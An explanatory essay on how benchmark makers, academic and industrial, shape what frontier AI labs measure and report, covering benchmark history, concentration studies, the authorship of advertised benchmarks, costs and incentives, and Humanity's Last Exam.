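# How academic benchmark makers influence what frontier AI labs work on

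## What a benchmark is and what power over one means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or photographs to label. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), publish benchmark scores when they announce new models. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that chief executives also quote shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

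University researchers wrote some of the best-known benchmarks, on budgets far smaller than the labs'. A few academics may therefore influence what the largest AI companies try to improve. That possibility matters particularly for safety. Capability benchmarks test how well a model performs tasks such as mathematics or programming, while safety benchmarks test whether it avoids harmful, deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour. If labs improve whatever the popular benchmarks measure, the availability of good benchmarks of each kind could affect how safe the models are.

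### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a classic benchmark into four parts: a task, a dataset, a scoring rule and a public ranking.

Suppose a university group writes a 500-question science exam for language models. The task is to answer multiple-choice questions in physics and chemistry. One item in the data describes a sealed, rigid flask of gas at 300 kelvin and one atmosphere of pressure, and asks what the pressure will be after the flask is heated to 600 kelvin. The options are (A) half an atmosphere, (B) one, (C) two and (D) four, and the answer key, which the model never sees, lists C. A short program adds an instruction to finish with a single letter and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the model. The model replies that pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature, and finishes with C. The program compares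 that letter with the key and records 1 for a match; any other letter would get 0. It then averages the results for all 500 questions, and the model's 431 correct answers give it a score of 86.2%. The model ranks second on the group's leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, just above a rival with 430 correct answers.

That place could easily have been different. Had the model finished with "two atmospheres" and no letter, a strict program would have recorded a 0 and the two models would have tied, even though the physics was right. Chance also affects the ranking. If the 500 questions are a random sample of those the group might have written, a score of 86.2% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points (the square root of 0.862 × 0.138 / 500), which is larger than the 0.2-point gap between the two models. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify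 treating such an average as a forecast of performance on new questions. The model must be independent of the test items, the items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent some task or ability and are "picked up by a community of researchers as a shared framework" for comparing methods. By this definition, the science exam is only a dataset until other people start using it.

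### How scores go wrong

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits once used to test new techniques, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), cites a study of sixty language-model benchmarks that found saturation to be the norm.

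Contamination means that a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions or answers. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes a dataset, commonly used to train large language models, that turned out to contain test items from the language benchmark GLUE. Benchmark makers usually guard against contamination with a held-out set, a batch of items they withhold so that developers cannot train on them.

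Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. A high score on the invented exam shows skill at choosing among four options, which a person could have without being able to run an experiment. Benchmark makers often don't establish that their tests measure what they claim to. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

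Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that when the company released Llama 4 in 2025, its team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores.

### From DARPA's contests to ImageNet

Researchers were sharing test data by the early 1960s. W. H. Highleyman of Bell Labs offered to mail his collection of handwritten characters to anyone who paid for copying and postage. The data had already proved useful. Orr and Kang report that a rival method with a published accuracy of 78.4% reached only 19.6% on Highleyman's characters.

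The practice became a norm only in the late 1980s, after two decades of unkept promises had caused funding for AI to dry up. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstruct this history from archives and 45 interviews. The US defence research agency, DARPA, had been giving large grants to a small circle at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT, and its managers could barely judge the results. According to a history of one programme, they gauged progress from the grantees' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager, proposed a speech recognition contest instead. Each team's program would transcribe recordings the team had never heard, the team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

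His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first round in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon submitted a system of hand-written rules, and the firm BBN submitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then won decisively a year later with five more teams invited.

The format became known as the common task framework, or common task method. Raji and colleagues list its elements as public training data, competitors enrolled in the same task, and a referee who scores the programs they submit. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. Raji and colleagues credit Fred Jelinek of IBM alongside Wayne and do not mention Sears. The speech researcher Kenneth Church recalled that, under this format, researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan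 quote him in *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning.

The format's most famous result came from ImageNet, which began as an academic collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a program called AlexNet beat the runner-up by about 11 percentage points. AlexNet was a neural network, a model made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Deep learning is the use of such networks with many layers. AlexNet's design closely followed one from 1989, but it was much larger, because graphics chips had made it practical to train a network with 60 million adjustable numbers. The best reported error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

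Ben Recht (2026) writes in *Benchmarking Culture* that the contest "is why we use neural networks today", though he jokes about offering a single cause. Koch and Peterson are more cautious, noting that neural networks were gaining on other image datasets and in language at about the same time. Still, a result on a shared test settled a decades-old argument in one season, after theory had failed to resolve it.

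### Did benchmarking narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson think benchmarking made the field efficient but also turned it into what they call a monoculture. Most sciences judge work through peer review, citation and slow argument, which Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation. Under it, accuracy competes with other virtues such as simplicity, explanation and economy. Benchmarking replaced much of this with formal evaluation, which ranks work on a single number. Once a top score became the usual way to get published, the safest career move was to improve the current winner slightly. After 2012 the winner was always deep learning. In a sample of 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues, covering 1993 to 2018, they find that work on neural networks grew sharply in 2013 while work on rival methods stayed flat, and so shrank as a share of a growing field.

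The history they tell also limits how much of this can be blamed on benchmarks. From 1987 to 2011 the field had benchmarks, yet researchers still pursued a variety of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks. The field narrowed when large datasets and cheap computing power favoured one method over the rest, and when companies rich in both replaced government as its main funders. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the paper, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where deep learning excelled, and deep learning's opacity made slower forms of judgement harder to apply. That seems more defensible than blaming benchmarks alone. Lotfi and colleagues add a cautionary case from around 2000, when support vector machines looked stronger on the tests of the day and researchers drifted away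 from neural networks, which later overtook them.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt answers critics of benchmarking, though he doesn't name Koch and Peterson. He concedes every complaint he lists, including the charge that benchmarks give big technology companies a structural advantage, but argues that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". According to statistical theory, researchers should keep the test data locked away and use it only once. Instead, they put it on the internet and tested against it tens of thousands of times, which should have produced models fitted to the quirks of one test.

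Years of repeated testing on ImageNet did not, for the most part, corrupt its results. When Recht and three co-authors rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was also smaller for newer models, whereas repeated testing would be expected to make it larger if it had corrupted the results. Hardt concludes that a benchmark is useful for ranking models, and that the scores themselves mean little outside its dataset.

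One possible explanation is that researchers mostly publish a result only when it clearly beats the previous best. Avrim Blum and Hardt turned this habit into a procedure, the Ladder, in which a leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the record by some margin and otherwise repeats the old record. They proved that a leaderboard run this way accurately measures the performance of its best model. Failed attempts reveal little about the hidden answers, so competitors have little to overfit to.

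This evidence bears on whether the top-ranked model on a benchmark deserved its rank. It doesn't show whether the benchmark was worth competing on, or who stayed away because their work would have scored badly, so most of Koch and Peterson's complaint still stands. The evidence also comes largely from image classification, and Hardt himself warns that it is weaker for language models. These models train on so much of the internet that nobody outside a model's developer knows how well its training prepared it for a given test. When rankings combine many tasks, adding a weak model can also change the order at the top. Hardt has since expanded the argument into a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026).

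### Kinds of power

In its speech contests, DARPA chose the problem, defined success, ran the competition and paid the winner. A university group that publishes a test today may have only some of these powers.

Power over the problem is the ability to say what is worth being good at. Of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 118 are dog breeds, so for some years companies competed at telling similar breeds apart. What a maker leaves out can matter as much. In the data used to build MNIST, census employees wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the test digits, but MNIST's makers mixed the two groups together. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think this was a sensible simplification for the 1990s. It also meant that competitors didn't have to handle digits from unfamiliar groups of writers. Benchmark makers turned to that kind of difficulty only decades later.

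Power over the scoring rule is easier to overlook. ImageNet's contest let a program name five categories per picture and counted the answer correct if the official label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". The guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks, while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer and a street sign earns nothing, even if the dog is sitting in a street. When other researchers rescored models with expert labels that allowed several answers per picture, the differences between the models shrank.

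A benchmark maker can also have power over acceptance, which is the power to decide whose result counts. Netflix, the film-rental company, had this power in the million-dollar contest it ran from 2006 to 2009 to improve its recommendations. It kept about three million film ratings secret, using half for the running leaderboard and the other half to determine the winner. A maker who posts both questions and answers online gives up most of this power, because any developer can then score its own model.

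*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) says that whoever designs and maintains a set of tests decides what it measures, how to weight the parts, how hard to make it and when to retire it. The last claim overstates the makers' power, because users usually decide whether to adopt a test and keep using it. Researchers were still working with MNIST two decades after its release, long after it had become so easy that it no longer separated good methods from one another.

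According to Orr and Kang, a dataset tends to become a benchmark after a team picks it because it is convenient or familiar and the team's model becomes famous. Everyone who wants to claim an improvement must then report results on the same data. The maker may have intended the dataset for something else. In one count they cite, over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains. Highleyman called his own dataset an "unintended, incomplete" standard and hoped that someone would replace it with a better one.

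DARPA could make researchers take its tests because it paid for their research. The university group with the 500-question exam has no such power over labs. It can choose the questions, set the scoring rules and refuse a suspicious result, but a lab that dislikes its ranking can leave the score out of its release announcement.

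## Who makes the benchmarks that labs report

Labs choose which scores to report, so a benchmark maker influences them only when they report its test. Whether a few academics set the field's tests therefore depends on how many makers produce the tests people use and where those makers work. Datasets from about a dozen institutions, many of them universities, accounted for more than half of all dataset use in research papers up to 2021. By 2025, company employees outnumbered academics among the people who wrote the tests that AI developers advertised.

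### Research papers up to 2021

The best count for the earlier period comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue set up by Facebook researchers that lists which papers use which datasets. They credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it, since the last author in this field usually heads the research group. In June 2021 the catalogue gave them 43,140 usable records of a paper using a dataset, from 26,535 papers. Twelve institutions had made the datasets in more than half of those records.

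Koch and colleagues also computed a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one party has everything. Here, it is the average absolute difference, across all pairs of institutions, in how often papers use their datasets, divided by twice the average use. The coefficient had risen above 0.80. South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank data they cite, has a Gini coefficient of 0.63 for income.

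When they loosened their matching rules and admitted 78,289 records, nine institutions accounted for half. In order of use, these were Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, the Max Planck institutes, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Six of the nine are universities or research institutes, so "a few academics" is a reasonable description for this period, though the other three are companies. The count credits only the last author, so a dataset made jointly by a university and a company counts for just one of them. Datasets with academic authors can also be funded from outside academia. Of the eight datasets that dominated face recognition research, four, with about a third of the use, were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

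Concentration was rising within individual research topics as well. By 2020 the Gini coefficient for dataset use was 0.60 in the median topic, an estimated increase of about 0.11 since 2015 after adjusting for the size and age of topics. Researchers were still making new datasets. In the median topic, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that topic, but 57.8% of papers used one made for a different topic. Image generation was an extreme case, with only about 7.5% of its papers testing on data made for image generation.

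Language research, which today's frontier models grew out of, was partly an exception. In the median language topic, researchers borrowed datasets only 27.4% of the time, and concentration grew more slowly, if at all. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to collect and label than images, but they leave the question open. The overall pattern was driven largely by computer vision, so it may not have held for the tests later used on language models.

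Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used the same catalogue to follow 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Most were hardly used. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined, and the top 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%.

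Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 neglected ones, all with first results in 2018, to see what the successful ones had in common. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading university or company, compared with a fifth of the neglected ones. Of the popular datasets, 35% had a public leaderboard, while none of the neglected ones did. Launching a dataset through a competition seemed to make no difference. The result on prestige is weak. Because the study tested seven attributes, a standard correction would require a p-value of about 0.007 or lower, which the leaderboard result meets (p = 0.002) but the prestige result does not (p = 0.024). Even if the link with prestige is real, well-known groups may simply build better datasets. The sample also shows that the field was still largely academic, since 33 of the 40 datasets had a first or last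 author in academia or another public institution, and 11 had one in a company (a few had both).

Papers With Code is incomplete. Koch and colleagues found that it included 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences, though the included papers had received 89.3% of the citations. Ott and colleagues estimated that it held only about a third of record-setting results. These gaps would distort the data on obscure benchmarks more than on famous ones, so they are unlikely to have created the concentration at the top.

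### An index of benchmark authority

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, tried to measure the same thing for language models. They began with 248 benchmarks from a registry kept by Evidently AI, a company that makes software for testing AI systems. For each one they collected its citations and its stars on GitHub, the website where programmers share code and mark the projects they like. They combine the two into an index of benchmark authority:

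authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

The institutions behind a benchmark divide this number equally, and an institution's own authority is the sum of its portions.

If a university and a company jointly make a benchmark with 1,000 citations and 500 stars, its authority is the natural logarithm of 1,001 (6.91) plus a quarter of the natural logarithm of 501 (1.55), or 8.46. Each institution receives half, 4.23. The split does not depend on who did the work, so each would get half even if the university wrote every question and the company lent one adviser.

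The logarithm matters more than the split. If the benchmark had ten times the citations and stars, its authority would rise only from 8.46 to 11.34, or by about a third. If another institution made ten minor benchmarks, each with 100 citations and 50 stars, each would have an authority of 5.60, for a total of 56. Together, those ten would have as many citations and stars as the original benchmark but over six times its authority. An institution therefore climbs the index mostly by putting its name on many benchmarks. A professor whose single test appears in every lab's release announcement would have little effect on the index, even though the premise is about just that sort of person.

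By this measure, the top institution out of 424 holds about 31% of all authority, the next two hold 9.4% and 8.3%, and the three together hold about 49%. In a separate catalogue of AI models, the most prolific developer made about 17% of the models. Cebrian and colleagues conclude that influence over testing is more concentrated than the production of models.

The paper doesn't name the three leaders, but it ranks institutions by a different measure. It maps a network of 2,402 benchmarks, authors and institutions and calculates each one's degree centrality, the fraction of the others it links to directly. Google comes first with 17.5%, followed by Microsoft with 6.2% and Stanford with 5.2%. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley are next, and OpenAI is tenth. On this evidence, the largest single maker of benchmarks also trains frontier models.

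Dan Hendrycks and the language researcher Yejin Choi are tied as the best-connected individuals in the network. Hendrycks was the lead author of MMLU, the multiple-choice test that chief executives quote to shareholders. Five of his MMLU co-authors are also among the ten best-connected people: Dawn Song, Collin Burns, Mantas Mazeika, Andy Zou and Steven Basart. Each of the ten links to less than 1% of the network, even though this overlap makes them look very much like a small circle of academics. The network only covers who worked with whom, not whether anyone used the result.

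Link counts can be misleading, as the ranking of benchmarks shows. BIG-bench, a crowdsourced collection of more than 200 small tests, has links to 18.8% of the network, or about 450 nodes. The second-ranked benchmark has links to 2.9%, and MMLU isn't in the top ten. A benchmark in this network can link only to its authors and their institutions, so BIG-bench ranks first because it had a huge team. Google researchers coordinated BIG-bench, and that one project may explain much of Google's own lead.

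### Errors in the index

Some of the published figures contradict each other. Besides the shares, Cebrian and colleagues report a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of all participants' shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and a hundred equal firms score 0.01. The index they report for benchmark authority is 0.042, but an institution with a 31% share would contribute 0.31 × 0.31 = 0.096 by itself, more than twice that total. If 0.042 is right, no institution can hold more than about 20%. Their table of robustness checks gives 0.020 instead, which would cap the largest share at 14%.

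The Gini coefficient has a similar problem. For authority across institutions, it is 0.89 in the text but 0.675 in the table of robustness checks. A chart of benchmarks by country, where the United States, China and the United Kingdom account for 83% of the total, shows a coefficient of 0.889, so the text may have mistakenly used the country figure for institutions. A coefficient of 0.675 would still mean a very unequal distribution, but the claim that "three institutions hold half of all authority" needs checking against the underlying data before anyone repeats it.

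The affiliation data is also unreliable. Cebrian and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to name each author's institution in the year the paper was published. They say in one place that they didn't merge different names for the same institution, and in another that they merged the obvious ones. About a quarter of the benchmarks lacked structured information on affiliations, and "unknown" ranks seventh among the best-connected institutions. They acknowledge much of this and call their measures indicative.

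Even a corrected version would measure attention from researchers and programmers, which is only loosely related to what labs report in release announcements. Cebrian and colleagues compared their 20 highest-ranked benchmarks with the core tests in HELM, a suite that Stanford researchers selected for broad coverage. The only tests on both lists were MMLU and two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH.

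### Would more benchmarks spread the influence?

Cebrian and colleagues also built a simulation to find out what makes influence concentrate. At each step a new evaluator arrives. With a small probability she publishes a benchmark of her own, and otherwise she picks an existing one. Her chance of picking a particular benchmark is proportional to

authority^1.5 × e^(−β × overuse)

Under the first factor alone, an evaluator is eight times as likely to choose a benchmark with four times the authority of another, so popular benchmarks become more popular. The second factor penalizes overfitting. Each use of a benchmark adds one to its overuse score, which slowly falls while people use other tests, and β sets how strongly evaluators avoid overused benchmarks.

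They ran the simulation for 10,000 steps with many combinations of the penalty and the rate at which new benchmarks appeared. When almost no new benchmarks appeared, a single one got nearly all the attention, however harsh the penalty. When new benchmarks appeared at a rate of at least one per 10,000 steps, the concentration index fell below 0.2 and stayed low almost regardless of the penalty. Taken literally, this means people who dislike the dominance of a few tests should write new ones, and persuading others to avoid the old ones would achieve little.

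The threshold is hard to believe. At a rate of one in 10,000, a run of 10,000 steps produces one new benchmark on average, but an index below 0.2 requires at least six benchmarks, because five with equal shares give exactly 0.2. The direction of the effect is more plausible, since attention can spread across more benchmarks when more are created.

In the real field, the number of new benchmarks rose steeply after 2021, but when Cebrian and colleagues estimated how concentration had changed over time, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. Koch and colleagues had already found that research communities created new datasets but then used the old ones. New benchmarks probably reduce concentration when people adopt them, but getting them adopted is harder than creating them.

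### What developers advertised in 2025

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, come closest to answering who makes the benchmarks that labs report, because they started from the labs' announcements. They recorded by hand every benchmark in the press release or blog post for 139 model releases from 2025. The 11 developers were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI in the West, and Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. They found 231 benchmarks and reported that none dealt with safety. They left out system cards, the longer technical documents on a model's tests and risks that may accompany a release, so the data cover the benchmarks developers chose to advertise, not everything they measured.

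Of the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia, and most of the rest worked at non-profit organisations. The balance differs by region and is shifting towards companies.

| Benchmarks in release announcements | Authors in industry | Authors in academia |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| All developers, benchmarks published in 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Western developers | 52.3% | 38.2% |
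| Western developers, benchmarks published in 2025 | 64.5% | 27.9% |
| Chinese developers | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Chinese developers, benchmarks published in 2025 | 46.2% | 45.4% |

These are shares of authors, not of benchmarks. If one company writes a test with 40 authors and four university groups write tests with five authors each, industry supplies two-thirds of the authors but one-fifth of the tests. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many subjects, lists hundreds of contributors and so has a large effect on any count of authors. About 8% of the authors had more than one affiliation, and roughly a third of those combined a company with another kind of organisation. Still, industry supplied 64.5% of the authors and academia 27.9%, so academic groups could dominate the newest tests only if industry teams were far larger on average.

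Developers also supply their own tests. Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 had at least one author from a developer that then reported its own model's score on the benchmark. OpenAI reported results on ten that it had made itself. Slightly more than half of the 36 came out in 2025, so the practice seems to be growing.

Developers also differed widely in what they reported. In all, 146 benchmarks (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. To find the benchmarks with the broadest support, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers using each one by the number of releases featuring it and took the square root. A benchmark in 16 releases from nine developers would score 12. One in 36 releases from a single developer would score only 6, so a company can't push a benchmark to the top just by releasing many models.

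AIME 2025, the most frequently reported test, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Preferences also differed by region. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. MMMU, which combines questions with images, ranked second in the West and thirtieth in China.

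The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for high-school students, and no AI researcher wrote it. Developers adopted its questions because they were hard, public and had short numerical answers. Two of the other 14 tests at the top are also mathematics contests. OpenAI made SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection from a programming test that began at Princeton.

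Academics wrote much of the rest. GPQA Diamond came mainly from New York University, and Samuel Bowman, one of its authors, is third on Cebrian and colleagues' list of the best-connected individuals. Hendrycks has had even more influence, since five of the 15 most popular tests go back to him and his collaborators. He co-wrote MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, and the other two are adaptations of MMLU: MMLU-Pro is a harder version by another group, and MMMLU is a translation. Hendrycks wrote MMLU as a graduate student at Berkeley, but he developed Humanity's Last Exam outside academia, at a non-profit organisation working with the data company Scale AI.

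A few outsiders can get a test into announcements across the industry, but they are a tiny minority of the people who write benchmarks, and their success may not last. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, when they released GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Top models had come close to the maximum on both tests, although a developer may also drop a test to save money or because the result is unflattering. Newer tests such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam took their place. An index based on accumulated citations would miss this change, because MMLU keeps its citations after labs stop reporting it.

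Success among academics doesn't guarantee attention from labs either. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) assembled 522 prominent benchmarks from industry indices that track AI progress, papers at top conferences, and labs' system cards. It also examined 523 conference benchmarks about organisations or games, and only 48 of those were in the prominent sample. The study argues a case about what benchmarks leave out, and two of its authors work at Mercor, which supplies AI labs with expert-written tasks, but neither fact should affect this count.

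The benchmarks that labs report can also influence which ones researchers examine. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected benchmarks to audit for errors partly from the release reports for five recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It kept the tests that appeared in at least two of those reports, on the reasoning that a test several developers had independently chosen must count as serious evidence of capability.

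## Why researchers build benchmarks

Most benchmark makers publish their tests for anyone to use and receive no fee when a lab reports a score, but they can gain recognition. Researchers who test a method on a dataset normally cite the paper that introduced it, so a popular test keeps collecting citations long after its makers have finished it. Writing a test also lets a university group contribute to research on models it could not afford to train. Researchers get these rewards mostly for launching a test, and much less for checking its answers or keeping it up to date.

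### Citations and publication

Koch and colleagues' count of dataset use up to 2021 gives a rough idea of how unequal the rewards are. The twelve leading institutions averaged about 1,800 uses each. Bernard Koch said in a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, that the study covered roughly 400 institutions, so the rest averaged fewer than 60. He added that the leading institutions mostly owed their position to one or two datasets, which suggests that a single success can make an institution prominent.

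Koch also explained that use is concentrated on a few datasets because a result on one that everybody recognises makes a paper look more legitimate, even when the researcher knows of another that suits her problem better. Orr and Kang add that people treat frequent use and a high citation count as signs that the community has vetted a dataset. The citations that reward a dataset's creators for past use therefore also encourage further use.

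Papers about datasets often didn't fit conferences that mainly published algorithms. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. In its first year the track received 484 submissions and accepted 174, or 36% (NeurIPS, 2021). Submissions rose to 987 in 2023 and 1,820 in 2024, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The acceptance rate had fallen to 25.3% by 2024, as the organisers brought the track's standards into line with the main conference. In 2025 the track received 1,995 submissions, only about 10% more than the year before. The track also gives its own best paper awards, and Koch and colleagues won one in the first year. A young researcher can now publish a benchmark at a leading conference, though getting it accepted is no longer easy.

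In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations and Datasets" and said it would treat evaluation as a subject of scientific study (NeurIPS, 2026). Its call for papers counts auditing and stress-testing as part of evaluation (NeurIPS, 2026). A paper that finds faults in an existing benchmark therefore has a stronger claim to publication than before.

It is much harder to show that benchmarks bring their makers jobs or grants. Hendrycks supervised Humanity's Last Exam after working on MMLU, but a single career isn't enough evidence to tell how much a benchmark contributed to it. In 2022 Koch was still urging governments and companies to fund dataset creation, which suggests that grants for it were scarce. A few makers have built businesses, including the university researchers behind the chatbot ranking LMArena. Companies that sell data to AI developers have a clearer commercial interest, because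 a hard test can advertise their access to experts.

### What a test costs

Machine learning researchers often get noticed by beating a record, which favours whoever has the most computing power. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that large labs can spread this work over many people and machines, while small groups struggle to get attention even for good ideas. He proposes giving more credit to small experiments that test a single idea. Small groups can also get noticed by building a benchmark, since they only have to test models that others have trained.

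Asking a model a benchmark's questions is cheap. A model that writes 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and produce) for each of 2,500 questions writes 40 million in total. If its developer charges $10 per million, those tokens cost $400.

Writing good questions can cost far more. In the conference talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, Heiner (2026) estimated the cost of a hypothetical programming benchmark with 1,000 tasks, each of which takes a software engineer 60 hours to create. An engineer who costs $500,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $250 an hour, so each task costs $15,000 and the whole benchmark costs $15 million. Replacing a third of the tasks every year, as models learn to solve them, would cost another $5 million annually.

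Heiner works for Surge, a company that sells expert-made data, so he has an interest in persuading people that good tests are expensive. His numbers are also assumptions. A university might pay much less than $250 an hour, and an exam question takes less time to write than a programming project. But even at $50 an hour, his benchmark would cost $3 million, which few research groups could raise. Demand is also moving towards these expensive tests. Baack and colleagues found that during 2025 developers increasingly advertised results on agentic tasks, in which a model plans and uses tools over many steps, while mathematics and general knowledge became less prominent. A small group can still write a hard exam, but exams may become a smaller part of what labs report.

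Benchmark makers who can't pay these prices take shortcuts, and Heiner links each one to a defect. Copying public material risks contamination, using few tasks makes scores noisy, and cheap workers may lack the necessary expertise. Tasks written with AI assistance tend to stay within what AI can already do, which is a serious flaw in a test meant to measure progress beyond that.

### Competition and agreement

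A benchmark maker also needs other people to want to compete. Orr and Kang describe benchmarking as a sport, meaning a contest for recognition under standard rules. Basketball courts have the same lines in Toronto and New Orleans, so people can compare wins in the two cities. A shared dataset lets them compare models in the same way. One contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, asked entrants to tell students' essays from essays written by language models. About 2,800 people submitted 38,900 entries for a share of $110,000.

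In Orr and Kang's account, this culture developed in three steps, roughly two decades apart. Highleyman's handwritten characters gave researchers common data, DARPA's contests gave them standard procedures, and the Netflix Prize gave them a large public competition. The account is better at explaining why people use benchmarks than why anyone makes them. Highleyman, for instance, offered to share his characters only after several labs had asked for copies.

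In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) argues that benchmarks spread because they reduce conflict. AI researchers have fought for decades over basic questions, such as whether to build systems from symbols and rules or from neural networks. They have also faced attacks from outsiders. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter about speech recognition that complained of "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers" and discouraged further funding. Campolo draws on the linguist Mark Liberman, who traces benchmarking to the field's attempt to recover from this attack by making simple, measurable progress. Campolo compares this with the US Army Corps of Engineers, which adopted cost-benefit analysis only when its engineers' judgement came under political pressure.

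Benchmarks ease disputes over theory because researchers who disagree about how language works can still agree on which program made fewer errors. Benchmarks also give funders evidence of progress and give researchers quick feedback, which Liberman called "addictive" and likened to gambling.

Campolo presents this as a hypothesis, and he warns that benchmark results can't explain why people chose a particular benchmark. But his account helps explain why there is always demand for new ones. Once a benchmark is saturated, it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another, so researchers usually build a harder one. After the language benchmark GLUE, for example, its makers released SuperGLUE.

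### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the best models were scoring about 90% on MMLU, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and Scale AI designed, ran and funded a project to build a harder benchmark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came out in January 2025, and the journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature* a year later. The *Nature* version says the exam should give scientists and policymakers a common measure of AI progress, a reason safety groups often give for testing capabilities.

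The organisers asked academics around the world to write the questions. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

The final public set has 2,500 questions, so at least 1,950 of them won no prize. The prize money averages $200 a question across the whole set, compared with Heiner's $15,000 a task. Co-authorship probably persuaded many people to contribute for so little money. The organisers credit both incentives, but they had no way to separate the effects of money, publication and the fun of defeating a machine.

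The organisers had other interests. The *Nature* paper lists no competing interests, although Scale AI sells data to AI developers and hosts a ranking of models on the exam.

### What the rewards favour

A test is more newsworthy when the best models fail it, and the organisers selected questions for difficulty. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question qualified if all but one did. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 qualifying questions. Reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000, from which the organisers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private held-out set.

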